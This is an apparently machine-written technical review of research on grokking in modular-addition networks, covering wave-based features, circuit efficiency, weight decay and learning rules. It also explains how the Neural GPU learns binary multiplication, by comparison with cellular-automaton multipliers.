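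ReLU networks train more reliably, but their neurons don't keep as closely to a single frequency. When the researchers started each ReLU neuron with one frequency, faint waves appeared at three and five times that frequency in the input weights, and at two and three times in the output weights. By their calculation, the push towards each multiple weakens with the square of that multiple, so the original frequency remains by far the strongest. These extra waves may be why Morwani and colleagues found only about 90% of the squared strength at one frequency.

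### Deriving the waves from the table

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) object in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* that this analysis divides the weights into waves from the start, and so assumes that waves are the right patterns to look for. They instead derive the waves from what they call probability signatures, which are statistics of the training problems.

The informative signature of a is the joint probability of b and the answer when a is known. If a is 3, then b = 0 goes with the answer 3, b = 1 with 4, and so on, so the signature is a shift of the whole ring by a places. The simplest signature, the probability of each answer when only a is known, doesn't help the network because it is the same for every a. On the complete table for modular addition, all the answers are equally likely.

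The waves are the patterns that a shift only multiplies by a constant. For a shift by one place, each value in such a pattern must be the previous value times the same factor ω. After p steps the pattern is back at its start, so ω^p = 1. The complex numbers that satisfy this equation are the rotations by 0, 1, 2, … steps of 360°/p, and the patterns they produce are the waves, each with its cosine and sine combined into one complex number. A shift by any other distance is a repeated shift by one place, so it also multiplies each wave by a constant, whatever the value of a.

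When Wang and colleagues write the training equations in terms of these patterns, each frequency again develops on its own. With separate weights for a and b, the strength U of a wave in a neuron's input weights changes at the rate

C × V × W × cos D − λU

where V and W are the wave's strengths in the other input weights and the output weights, C is a constant, and λ is the strength of weight decay. The equations for V and W have the same form. Without weight decay, these are essentially the equations from the lottery ticket account.

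Starting from waves was logically sound because any list of numbers is a sum of waves, and the finding that the frequencies don't interact was a result rather than an assumption. The advantage of the signatures is that they show which patterns to look for in other tables. Wang and colleagues report that the same method correctly predicted the patterns that networks learn for XOR, an operation that compares binary numbers digit by digit. The method also fits Gu and colleagues' findings. If we rename the numbers in an addition table, the shifts still share a set of waves, only in a different order. In a random Latin square, each value of a rearranges the numbers in its own way, and these rearrangements generally have no pattern in common except the constant one.

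The account also depends less on having the complete table. If the training set is a random sample of the pairs, the equations gain an error term that averages to zero over possible samples. Random wrong answers in the training set weaken the term that drives the waves, in proportion to the fraction of answers that are wrong. The approximation still assumes small weights and an activation function that is curved at zero. ReLU has a corner there, so the team used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, in the experiment described next.

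Weight decay sets a deadline in these equations. A frequency takes off only if it would have done so without decay within a certain time, and doubling λ halves that time. To see the effect of λ, Wang and colleagues trained networks on 80% of the pairs, a tenth of them with random answers:

| Weight decay λ | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | learned all the training answers, 0% on held-out pairs |
| 0.0001 | almost 100% on held-out pairs and on the random answers |
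| 0.0005 | generalised, and ignored the random answers |
| 0.001 | training failed |

At first, the weights of most neurons shrank towards zero. The weights of a few grew, and these neurons had one dominant frequency. The random answers contributed almost nothing to this growth. However, weight decay isn't always necessary, because some networks trained by Power and colleagues and by Gromov generalised without it.

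### Other ways of training

All the networks so far learned by backpropagation, which calculates the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) used neither backpropagation nor neurons. Their method, the recursive feature machine, answers a new problem based on its similarity to the training problems. It then measures which changes to the input affect its predictions most, gives those changes more weight when judging similarity, and repeats. The method also groks modular arithmetic and learns features similar to those of neural networks. This suggests that the preference for waves comes at least partly from the table of answers, as we would expect from the signature account, although that account's growth equations don't apply to a method without neurons.

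The training method still matters within neural networks. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, compared many learning rules on addition modulo 31. A learning rule calculates a signal for each weight and turns these signals into weight changes. The ReLU network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and trained on 60% of the pairs.

Every rule that led to grokking produced the same kind of wave-based calculation, but the rules differed in how many neurons took part. To count them, the team measured the size a of each neuron's outgoing weights in the first hidden layer and calculated

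(sum of all a)² / (sum of all a²)

This measure is 256 if all the neurons have equally large outgoing weights and 1 if only one neuron has any. It was about 154 after training with backpropagation and Adam, a close relative of the optimiser that Nanda and colleagues used. Deep feedback control, a rule that pushes the network's output towards the right answer and trains each layer on the resulting change in its activity, gave about 235.

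Sager and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the strength of the training signal each neuron receives. They therefore rescaled the signals in ordinary backpropagation to be equally strong for every neuron, without changing their direction. The count rose to 254, while held-out accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. When they applied the change to a network that had already grokked, the calculation spread over nearly all the neurons while held-out accuracy stayed above 98%.

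Further tests showed that the share of neurons in use depends on the strength of each neuron's signal relative to its weight decay. Rescaling each neuron's weight decay while leaving the signals alone also spread the calculation over 99% of the neurons. When the signals were equalised but each neuron's ratio of signal to decay was kept the same, the share of neurons in use stayed at 57%. The small number of active neurons in a typical grokked network is therefore partly a product of the training method, not a requirement of modular addition.

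After training, the network with the spread-out calculation tolerated the random removal of neurons better, while the concentrated one adapted faster to subtraction. The concentrated network reached 90% held-out accuracy on subtraction after 640 passes through the training data, compared with 1,540 for the spread-out network and 1,410 for a network trained from scratch. About two thirds of its advantage over the spread-out network came from its nearly unused neurons, which were free to learn the new combinations of waves. Both networks learned multiplication more slowly than one trained from scratch, taking at least 1,800 passes compared with 1,200, presumably because multiplication needs the numbers in a different order on the ring.

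Networks trained with some learning rules never developed waves. One of these rules, feedback alignment, sends the error signal back through fixed random weights instead of the network's own. Another, sign-SGD, uses only the direction of each weight's slope, not its steepness. Networks trained with these rules learned all their training pairs, but their held-out accuracy was still close to zero after 15,000 passes. They had the same table and layers as the networks that grokked, so the table and layers don't guarantee waves.

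Sager and colleagues found that networks that only memorised kept much larger weights in directions that barely affect the training answers. These leftover weights measured between 26 and 135, compared with averages of 5.3 to 8.5 for the rules that led to grokking. They think weight decay normally removes this excess once a network has learned its training pairs, but a signal that doesn't follow the slope of the loss can keep it in place. The measure completely separates the two groups of rules, but it doesn't predict which runs under the same rule will generalise.

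## How a network moves from memorised answers to the rule

If leftover weights can keep a network from generalising, learning the rule may involve removing weights as well as building new ones. Nanda and colleagues tracked both processes in their p = 113 network. They trained it for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. In their setup, each epoch was a single training step.

### Three phases of one run

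Held-out accuracy stayed low for most of the first 10,000 epochs, so the team could not use it to track what was changing inside the network. They built two other measures from the five key frequencies of the finished network.

- Restricted loss keeps only the constant term and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies, and deletes everything else from the logits. If it is low, the waves can answer the problems on their own.
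- Excluded loss deletes the key frequencies and keeps everything else. The team measured it on the training problems. If it is low, the network can answer these problems without the waves. A stored table spreads over all 56 frequencies, so deleting five of them should hardly affect it.

| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
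|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |

During the second phase, the network already answered its training problems correctly, and its training loss barely changed. But removing the waves made it do increasingly worse on those problems as training continued, so it must have been replacing stored answers with calculated ones. The sum of the squared weights fell during this phase and more sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drove both phases. By the time held-out accuracy jumped, the network had already built most of the wave calculation.

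A toy model by Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, helps explain why accuracy can rise so late. It adds up the logits of two lists of answers. The general list, with strength G, is right on every problem. The memorised list, with strength M, is right on the training problems but gives a confident wrong answer to every other problem. On a training problem, the correct answer therefore scores G + M. On a held-out problem, the correct answer scores G and one wrong answer scores M. With 113 possible answers and a total strength of 10, we get:

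| G | M | Training loss | Held-out loss | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.005 | 10.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.005 | 6.0 | 0% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.005 | 2.3 | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.34 | 100% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 100% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 100% |

The strengths change gradually, but held-out accuracy jumps when G overtakes M. In a real network, the stored answers interfere more with some problems than with others, so accuracy rises over a range of epochs.

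Nanda and colleagues' two measures can be calculated only after training, because the key frequencies aren't known until then. The team also says it cannot predict when the jump will come. A partly formed wave pattern does not guarantee a jump. Tian and colleagues found that some frequencies stood out weakly even in the networks that never generalised, which were trained with mirror-image pairs on the same side of the split.

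### Which solution needs less weight

The toy model is built on the assumption that strength moves from the memorised answers to the general ones. Varma and colleagues explain this shift by the efficiency of circuits, the mechanisms inside the network that turn inputs into logits. A circuit is more efficient if it produces larger logits with weights of the same size. Once the training answers are correct, larger logits still reduce the loss, but weight decay pushes the weights down. Together, these two pressures favour the more efficient circuit.

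On this account, grokking requires a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. In the toy model, the general circuit never took over when the team made it less efficient. When the model learned both circuits at the same speed, held-out loss fell from the start.

The account also predicts how efficiency depends on the amount of training data. The memorising circuit needs more weight for almost every new training pair, while the general circuit needs no more because it already gives the right answer. So there should be a critical dataset size below which memorising takes less weight than the general solution.

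Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. They isolated memorisation by training networks on random answers, and the general circuit by selecting networks whose logits got more than 95% of their strength from the waves. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same logit, while the general ones needed weights of the same size however large the dataset was.

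The most distinctive prediction is that a network should lose the rule if its dataset shrinks enough. The team trained networks on the full table to 100% accuracy, then continued training them on a small subset of the same problems. When the subset was below a certain size, held-out accuracy fell to almost zero, which they call ungrokking. The threshold was nearly identical for every strength of weight decay. Ungrokking counts against the idea that grokking is only a slow search for the rule, because these networks had already found the rule and saw no new or wrong answers afterwards.

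Near the threshold, the two circuits should be about equally strong. The team trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or 12% to 16% of the table. At least six ended up partly accurate, including one at 83%. This is weaker support for the theory, because it allowed for such cases but didn't strictly predict them, and because the team suspects that many of these networks would have become fully accurate with more training.

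The account has other gaps. Efficiency varied so much between random seeds that some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones. The number of training pairs also doesn't fully determine whether a network groks, since Tian and colleagues prevented grokking by rearranging the split without changing its size. Perhaps storing a pair and its mirror image takes little more than storing one of them, which would have made the effective dataset smaller. But Tian and colleagues trained their networks without weight decay, so the argument about efficiency doesn't directly apply to them.

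Tian and colleagues instead describe grokking geometrically. One region of weight settings fits the training pairs, and another, which overlaps it, fits the held-out pairs. A network groks if it reaches the first region long before it reaches the overlap. This is compatible with the efficiency account, and the learning rate and weight decay still determine how the network moves from the first region to the overlap.

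### A run in which the weights kept growing

A network can generalise without its weights shrinking first. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* also divides grokking into three stages, based on a p = 23 network trained on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2.

In the first stage, the network fits its training pairs and its weights grow rapidly. Every frequency in a neuron grows, though at different speeds, so the neuron contains a blurred version of the wave solution. In the second stage, the weights keep growing, but weight decay removes the weaker frequencies from each neuron and the held-out loss drops sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and accuracy slowly approaches 100%. In Nanda and colleagues' network, by contrast, the total squared weight was falling well before the held-out loss dropped. In both runs, the waves became cleaner as the networks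 generalised.

In the first stage, the network starts by learning the training pairs (a, b) whose mirror images (b, a) are also in the training set. Its accuracy on the other training pairs falls to zero before it learns those too. Held-out accuracy falls from about 5% to zero at the same time. Because a and b share their input weights, a network that has memorised a training pair also gets its mirror image right, even if the mirror image was held out. The network still fails on pairs missing from training in both orders, which shows that some held-out success requires no general rule.

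### Features that change late

Efficiency explains why the network ends up using the general circuit, but not why that circuit takes so long to form. Varma and colleagues leave that question open; another group of explanations addresses it. If a network starts with large weights, it can fit its training data by changing each weight only slightly. Its neurons then respond almost as they did at the start, and the network behaves like a model with fixed random features and adjustable output weights. Researchers call this lazy training. In rich training, the neurons' responses change, and only then can they become waves.

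Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) and Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) explain grokking as a transition from the first regime to the second. According to Song and Ye's (2026) summary in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Kumar's team traces the delay to the scale of the output, the size of the dataset, and how well the starting features suit the task. Lyu's team derives grokking in specific models from large starting weights and small weight decay.

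Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, report that in Lyu and colleagues' analysis, the switch comes after a time of order

(1/λ) × ln(α)

where α is the scale of the starting weights and λ is the strength of weight decay. Exponential decay gives the same form, since weights that shrink as e^(−λt) need a time ln(α)/λ to fall from size α to size 1. Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay. This agrees in direction with Nanda and colleagues' finding that networks with less weight decay took much longer to grok.

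Kumar and Sankaranarayanan provide direct evidence that features can change after a network has fitted its training data. They trained 20 ReLU networks on addition modulo 31, using an unusual training rule that takes steps of a fixed length however small the slope of the loss is. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, every network answered all its training problems correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Meanwhile, accuracy on held-out problems rose from zero to above 90%.

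The share of the neurons' activity that depended only on a + b rose from about 2% to 12%, compared with 40% in the single-frequency, largest-margin networks that Morwani and colleagues describe. The features became more wave-like while the training loss was almost flat, as the change-of-features account predicts. But the training rule keeps the weights moving even when the loss is flat, and the networks started with a deliberately large first layer, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

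The two accounts are mostly compatible, because one concerns which solution the network settles on and the other concerns when that solution's features appear. They differ on the role of the starting weights. Varma and colleagues accept that large starting weights can cause the delay in tasks such as image recognition, but expect some other cause in modular arithmetic. Song and Ye varied the starting scale in small transformers, but their results were inconclusive.

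### Is weight decay necessary?

In a third explanation, the cause is the computer's arithmetic. Once a network has fitted its training data, it can keep lowering the loss without learning anything new, by enlarging all its logits. According to Yildirim's *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that this growth leads to what they call softmax collapse.

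Rounding can cause this. 32-bit floating-point numbers keep about seven significant digits. If the wrong answers' terms in the softmax sum to less than about 0.00000006 of the correct answer's term, adding them to it leaves it unchanged. The correct answer's computed probability is then exactly 1 and the loss exactly 0, so the gradient for its logit vanishes. If this rounding causes the delay, weight decay would help by keeping the logits small, and any other limit on their size could replace it.

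The evidence on weight decay conflicts. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok modular arithmetic without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a restraint on how the network fits its data). But some networks trained by Power and colleagues and by Gromov generalised without weight decay. Varma and colleagues concede that such cases make their explanation incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent itself mildly favours efficient circuits, which would add to the effect of weight decay and explain why grokking is so slow without weight decay.

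Yildirim tested a hard limit on the size of a transformer's internal values and logits. After each stage, he rescaled the list of numbers for each position to length 1, and he rescaled the output weights to keep every logit between −10 and 10. On addition and multiplication modulo 113, training and held-out accuracy then rose together from the start, and the networks still used waves. On the shuffles of five cards, every network with the same limit memorised its training data, and none generalised in the time allowed.

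Yildirim removed the delay in a second way by fixing attention so that every position received an equal share. He suspects that ordinary transformers have too much freedom, which lets them settle into fragmented solutions such as the Pizza algorithm. This explanation doesn't fit well with Zhong and colleagues' results, since they found the Pizza algorithm in models with fixed attention.

Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, separately tested the changes that Yildirim had made together. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 with every combination of four settings, ten times each, for at most 50,000 epochs. For the runs with weight decay, the table gives the average epoch at which held-out accuracy passed 95%. All ten runs of each combination succeeded unless noted.

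| Output weights | Logit scale | Ordinary network | Lists rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | 1 | 44,100 (2 of 10 runs) | 4,500 |
| free | 10 | 21,900 | 2,760 |
| rescaled | 1 | 24,680 | 660 |
| rescaled | 10 | 9,420 | 820 |

Networks with both kinds of rescaling and a logit scale of 10 did not need weight decay. Without it, they still generalised in all ten runs, after 1,240 epochs on average. But when only the lists were rescaled and the output weights were left free, no run generalised without weight decay.

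The fastest combination, both kinds of rescaling with a logit scale of 1, keeps every logit between −1 and 1, so the network learns the rule without ever giving an answer a probability above about 6%. This supports the idea that large logits are a hindrance, but it doesn't show that rounding errors cause the delay. Hampton and colleagues point out that rescaling the lists changes both the size of the logits and the geometry, so their experiment can't separate the two effects.

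The benefit was also unreliable outside the main setup. A version that also started with ready-made waves succeeded in only one of ten runs on subtraction and none on addition modulo 59, although its starting frequencies were not adjusted for each modulus. It failed in every run with 10, 11, 12 or 16 layers.

These results suggest that weight decay is one of several ways to favour the rule over the stored answers. In some networks, limits on the hidden lists and output weights can replace it. Gromov's network learned the rule through plain gradient descent with neither, so an explicit restraint isn't always necessary.

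### What a memorising network already contains

In Nanda and colleagues' network, the key frequencies contributed little during the first 1,400 epochs. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, argues that a network already contains the rule in another sense by the time it has memorised its data. He trained ReLU networks with 256 neurons on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 97, with separate weights for a and b. In some runs, he replaced up to 30% of the training answers with wrong ones.

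At the end of training, the network with 30% wrong answers got 0.23% of the held-out problems right, less than the 1% expected from guessing. Swaroop then built an idealised copy of it:

1. For each neuron, he found the strongest frequency in the input weights for a.
2. He read off the phases of the strongest waves in the weights for a, for b and for the answer.
3. He discarded the weights and replaced them with clean waves at this frequency and these phases. The input waves were square, switching between two values, and the output waves were cosines. Every neuron's waves had the same height.

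This copy was 95.5% accurate on the held-out problems. (Square waves suited these networks better than smooth ones, as the input weights of the network trained on correct answers also switched between two values.)

Part of this accuracy comes from the rebuilding. Swaroop also built networks from scratch, choosing random input phases and setting each output phase to the sum of the two input phases. With 256 neurons, these networks reached 98.5% accuracy without any training. The idealised copy therefore needed little from the trained network beyond this phase relation, which is the one in Gromov's formula.

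Many neurons in the noisy network must still have had roughly the right relation between their three phases, hidden under stronger irregular weights. Only seven of its 256 neurons had a strongly dominant frequency, and even 16 perfect neurons gave only 7% accuracy in Swaroop's constructed networks. Swaroop doesn't report the same procedure on an untrained network, which would be the natural control, but we would expect accuracy near guessing if the phases were unrelated.

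The noisy network had also trained for at least 50,000 steps after its held-out accuracy last improved, so the 95.5% doesn't describe a network that has only just memorised. For that, Swaroop took copies at the moment when training accuracy first reached 99%:

| Wrong training answers | Network at 99% training accuracy | Its idealised copy | Final network | Its idealised copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
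| 0% | below 0.01% | 81.3% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 10% | below 0.01% | 88.3% | 56.6% | 99.5% |
| 30% | 0.11% | 65.0% | 0.23% | 95.5% |

So the phases were mostly correct by the time the networks had memorised their training data, and further training improved them. This is plausible given the growth equations in the previous section, in which the phase error shrinks quickly while the waves are still small.

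Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network already has, rather than discovering it. That seems too strong if having an algorithm means using it, because these networks got almost every held-out problem wrong. A better description is that some weights held most of the information needed to build the rule, but others masked it. Nanda and colleagues measured what the waves contributed to the logits, while Swaroop measured whether the waves' phases were right, so their results needn't conflict.

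Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found a similar gap with a test that doesn't assume the network uses waves. At various points in training, they fitted new output weights to the neurons' activations, using only the training answers. These weights reached 90% held-out accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own did. The activations therefore supported the rule before the network's output weights made full use of them.

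### Small networks can skip the delay

A network can grok only if it memorises faster than it learns the rule. Song and Ye measured both speeds in two-layer transformers, using division modulo p with half the table in training. They measured memorisation by timing how long a network took to fit the same number of random answers, and generalisation by timing how long it took to reach 99% held-out accuracy on division.

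They estimated that their networks can store about 0.785 bits per weight. For p = 113, the training answers amount to about 43,000 bits, so a network with roughly 55,000 weights could store them all. Somewhat larger networks still learned the rule before memorising the answers and generalised without delay, so grokking did not begin as soon as a network was large enough to memorise.

The time needed to memorise depended mainly on f, the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill. It followed

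epochs ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1 f)

so data that fills a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 epochs to memorise, and data that would fill half takes about 3,100. Larger networks also learned the rule faster, but the time they needed to memorise fell more steeply. Above a certain size, memorisation came first and the delay appeared.

Ranking ten primes from 97 to 139 by the network size at which the two times were equal gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size at which consistent grokking began. However, grokking typically began in networks about 32% smaller than those where the two times were equal. Song and Ye also fitted curves to both times and extended them to larger primes, where memorising takes longer because the table is bigger. From these curves, they predicted that no network of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. They found five exceptions, at 173,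 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

A network may also be memorising as it learns division, so the timing of generalisation is an imperfect measurement. The results still fit Varma and colleagues' condition that the general circuit must be slower to learn. They also show that a network can learn the rule with no delay.

### Delay without a new rule

A delay may also occur without a network learning any new features. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai, 2024) argues this using what its subtitle calls "a solvable model that groks without understanding". The model is linear, so it only takes weighted sums of fixed features and cannot develop waves or any other new feature.

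Linear models can show the delay when they have more weights than training examples, because some combinations of weights then have no effect on the training answers. Gradient descent leaves these combinations at their random starting values, which disturb the answers to other problems. Weight decay slowly removes them, and held-out accuracy rises. *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok* (Kam, Bessafi and Cadet, 2026) cites a proof by Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) that linear models on random features behave this way, with a delay proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay.

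These examples show that a late rise in held-out accuracy is not, by itself, evidence that a model has found a new procedure or understood the task. Halving the weight decay λ doubles the delay here too, so that relationship isn't specific to networks that learn features.

But linear models don't always show the delay. Kam and colleagues gave a linear model ready-made waves in a and b and trained its output weights on subtraction modulo 97. The answer depends on only one of these waves. With 1,089 waves available, the model reached 100% held-out accuracy without a delay. With 4,225, it reached only 18.5%, because the many irrelevant waves also helped to fit the training answers. The model didn't memorise first and generalise later in any setting. All the runs used the same weight decay, and they expect the delay to return as weight decay approaches zero.

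The better evidence that modular-addition networks learn a rule comes from their circuits. Nanda and colleagues measured excluded loss, which is the training loss after the network's key frequencies are removed. It rose while training accuracy stayed perfect, so the network had changed how it produced the same answers. Its neurons came to compute waves in a + b, which the finished network needed to answer correctly. A linear model with fixed random features can also become more accurate as its leftover weights shrink, but it has no neurons that could change in this way.

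## The Neural GPU: learning to multiply binary numbers of any length

Unlike the modular-addition networks, the Neural GPU can take numbers of any length, because its only symbols are the binary digits (bits) 0 and 1, the arithmetic sign and a blank. In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) trained it to multiply numbers of up to 20 bits and found no errors when they tested it on numbers of up to 2,000 bits.

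Memorized answers can't explain this, because there are about 1.1 trillion pairs of numbers even at 20 bits, and the training set had only 10,000 random examples of each length. The Neural GPU also has only about one weight for every six training examples, whereas Nanda and colleagues' network had about 59 weights for every training pair.

### A grid with one rule

The network's working memory is a grid with n rows and 4 columns, where n is the number of input symbols. Each cell holds a list of 24 numbers. An embedding turns each input symbol into 24 numbers, and the network writes these into the first column, one symbol per row. All other cells start at zero.

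The network receives no further input after that. It repeatedly updates all the cells at once by convolution. To compute each of the 24 new numbers in a cell, it forms a weighted sum of the 216 numbers in the surrounding 3 × 3 block, 24 from each cell. Every cell uses the same weights. Positions beyond the edge of the grid count as zero.

Kaiser and Sutskever put these convolutions into a convolutional gated recurrent unit, or CGRU, which computes a new grid from the old grid s:

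CGRU(s) = u ⊙ s + (1 − u) ⊙ tanh(U * (r ⊙ s) + B)

u = σ(U′ * s + B′)

r = σ(U″ * s + B″)

The star stands for convolution, and ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry. U, U′ and U″ are three sets of convolution weights, and B, B′ and B″ are constants. The function σ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and tanh into the range −1 to 1.

The grid u is the update gate. Where u is close to 1, the old value stays, and where it is close to 0, the new value replaces it. The reset gate r controls how much of each old value is used to calculate the new ones. With these gates, the network can change a few entries and leave the rest unchanged.

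Each step applies two such units in sequence, each with its own weights, and the network takes n steps. It then multiplies each list in the first column by an output matrix, which gives one logit per symbol. The output for each row is the symbol with the highest logit.

Each set of convolution weights contains 3 × 3 × 24 × 24 = 5,184 values. The two units have six sets between them, or 31,104 weights, and the remaining parts add a few hundred. The total doesn't depend on the length of the numbers being multiplied.

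### How 6 × 10 enters and leaves

Both numbers enter with the lowest bit first. The number 6 is 2 + 4, so its bits are 0110, and 10 is 2 + 8, so its bits are 0101. With the multiplication sign between them, they fill nine rows of the first column (shown here from left to right):

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | × | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
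| Correct output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | blank | blank | blank |

The output bits stand for 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 60. In general, two numbers of d bits fill 2d + 1 rows. Their product has at most 2d bits, so it always fits. If one number is shorter, zeros fill its highest places.

Multiplying out the bits gives (2 + 4) × (2 + 8) = 4 + 16 + 8 + 32. Each of these four terms is a partial product, the product of one bit from each number. Each falls in a different place of the answer, so nothing carries. But in 3 × 3, (1 + 2) × (1 + 2) gives 1 + 2 + 2 + 4, and adding the two 2s produces a carry into the next place.

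The partial product 4 comes from the bits in rows 2 and 7, but it belongs in row 3 of the output. The network therefore has to move information between rows as well as multiply and add.

### Why longer numbers need more steps

A convolution reaches only one row up or down, but the reset gate in the neighbouring row also depends on the row beyond it. A value can therefore affect cells up to two rows away in one unit, or four rows away in one step.

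The lowest bit of the product depends on the lowest bits of both numbers, which are in rows 1 and d + 2. For 2,000-bit numbers, these are 2,001 rows apart, so the network needs at least 501 steps to get this bit right. The 41 steps it takes for 20-bit numbers would be too few, because in that time a value can only affect cells up to 164 rows away. The network takes one step per input symbol, so it takes 4,001 steps for 2,000-bit numbers.

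The total work grows even faster. Each step updates 4n cells twice, so n steps make 8n² updates. That is 13,448 updates for 20-bit numbers and about 128 million for 2,000-bit numbers. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) contrast this with an ordinary recurrent network, whose total work grows only in proportion to n because it does a fixed amount of work per input symbol.

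Multiplying two d-bit numbers by the school method takes d² partial products, which is 400 for 20-bit numbers and 4 million for 2,000-bit numbers. An ordinary recurrent network soon performs too few operations for this method as the numbers get longer. Faster methods exist, but Kaiser and Sutskever chose multiplication partly because they knew of no linear-time algorithm for it. They describe the Neural GPU as the first neural network to learn an algorithm whose running time grows faster than the length of its input.

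"Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms" also calls the Neural GPU computationally universal, meaning it could in principle carry out any algorithm. This can only be true if the number of steps is unlimited, because a network that stops after n steps can't solve problems that need more computation than those steps allow.

### Multiplying with a line of simple cells

Multiplying two 2,000-bit numbers involves 4 million partial products, but the network has only 4,001 steps. This can be enough because all the rows work at the same time. Kaiser and Sutskever explain the network's power by comparing it to a cellular automaton. Mazoyer's *Computations on one-dimensional cellular automata* describes the one-dimensional kind, a line of identical cells that each have a finite number of possible states. At each step, every cell takes a new state that depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours.

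A row of the Neural GPU's grid corresponds to one of these cells, the 96 numbers in the row to the cell's state, and the shared weights to the rule. Kaiser and Sutskever point out two large differences: the grid holds continuous values, and the network has gates.

*A One-Dimensional Real-Time Iterative Multiplier* (Atrubin, 1965) describes a line of cells that multiplies two numbers. One bit of each number enters the first cell at every tick, lowest bits first. According to *Systolic Modular Multiplication* (Even, 1991), the product's bits leave the same cell in the same order without delay. Multiplying two d-bit numbers therefore takes about 2d ticks.

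To see how this is possible, call the bits of the two numbers u₀, u₁, u₂, … and v₀, v₁, v₂, …, starting with the lowest. The product of u₂ and v₃ belongs to place 5 of the answer, because 2 + 3 = 5, and so do all the other products whose indices add up to 5. One version of the design works as follows:

1. Cell 1 keeps the first two pairs of bits, u₀ and v₀ and then u₁ and v₁, and passes all later pairs to the right. Cell 2 keeps the first two pairs that reach it, u₂ and v₂ and then u₃ and v₃, and passes on the rest. The other cells do the same.
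2. When a new pair arrives, the cell multiplies the new bits, and those that arrived just before them, by its stored bits. When u₅ and v₅ reach cell 1, for example, it forms u₀v₅, u₅v₀, u₁v₄ and u₄v₁. All four belong to place 5.
3. The cell adds these products to any carries and to the bit its right neighbour has just sent. The total is never more than 7, so it fits into three bits.
4. The lowest bit of the total goes to the left neighbour, or leaves cell 1 as the next bit of the answer. The middle bit is worth twice as much, so the cell keeps it for the next place. The highest bit belongs two places further on. The cell sends it to the right neighbour, and it returns as part of that neighbour's total two ticks later, just when the cell needs it.

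The timing works because high bits enter before their products are due. The bits u₂ and v₂ enter at tick 2, but their product belongs to place 4 and isn't due until tick 4. That leaves one tick for the bits to move to cell 2 and one for the result to come back. Each further cell adds two ticks to the travel time and two to the time available.

For 6 × 10, cell 1 forms the partial products 4, 8 and 16, and cell 2 forms 32. Longer numbers need more cells, about one for every two bits, but the cells stay the same. Each needs only eleven bits of memory: six for the two stored pairs and the latest pair, three for the total, and two to track how many pairs have arrived.

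Mazoyer describes a simpler but slower method. The bits of one number stay in their cells, while the bits of the other move to the end of the line, bounce back and travel past them. When two bits meet, the cell multiplies them and adds the result to a partial sum, which moves one place to the left. One bit of the answer comes out every four ticks, so the time is still proportional to the length. *Which arithmetic operations can be performed in constant time in the RAM* (2022) also treats linear-time multiplication on cellular automata as established.

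The Neural GPU couldn't use either method unchanged, because these automata produce their answers one bit at a time at the end of the line, while the Neural GPU must have the whole answer in its grid after the last step. It has some time for the extra movement, since it applies 4d + 2 units to two d-bit numbers and Atrubin's design needs only about 2d ticks. But a gated convolution may need several units to do what an automaton does in one tick. The comparison makes it plausible that such a network can multiply, but doesn't prove that 31,000 weights are enough.

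### Training through 82 layers

Even if suitable weights exist, gradient descent still has to find them. At 20 bits, the network takes 41 steps of two units each, so the training signal must pass back through 82 layers. The update gate helps preserve this signal. Where the gate is close to 1, a unit copies its input and passes the signal back almost unchanged. Kaiser and Sutskever combined this gate with several training techniques.

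They trained the network with a curriculum, starting with short numbers and moving on to the next length only when the network got enough of the current problems completely right, for example 90%. One batch in five used a random length between 1 and 20 bits. Price and colleagues later found some evidence that a curriculum matters. When they trained networks on decimal multiplication without one, only very large networks fitted the training problems, and none could handle longer numbers.

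Kaiser and Sutskever also let the network use different weights at different steps early in training. They often used six sets, which the network cycled through from step to step. A penalty pulled each weight towards its average over the six sets and became stronger each time the curriculum advanced. When training reached the maximum length, they replaced the six sets with their average and continued with that single set. Without this technique, few networks with 24 numbers per cell fitted even the training problems for multiplication, and those few failed on longer numbers. With it, almost all the networks fitted the training problems.

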